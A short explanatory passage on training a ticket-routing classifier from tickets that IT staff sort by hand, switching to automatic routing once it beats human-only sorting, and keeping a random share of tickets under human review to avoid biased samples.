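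The IT department may not have to buy labels, because every ticket that a person sorts becomes a labelled case. It can begin by having people sort every ticket, and start automatic routing once a classifier has a lower loss on recent tickets than leaving them all to people. It should still send a random share of tickets to people after that, because the tickets the classifier withholds are the hard ones and don't represent the whole.
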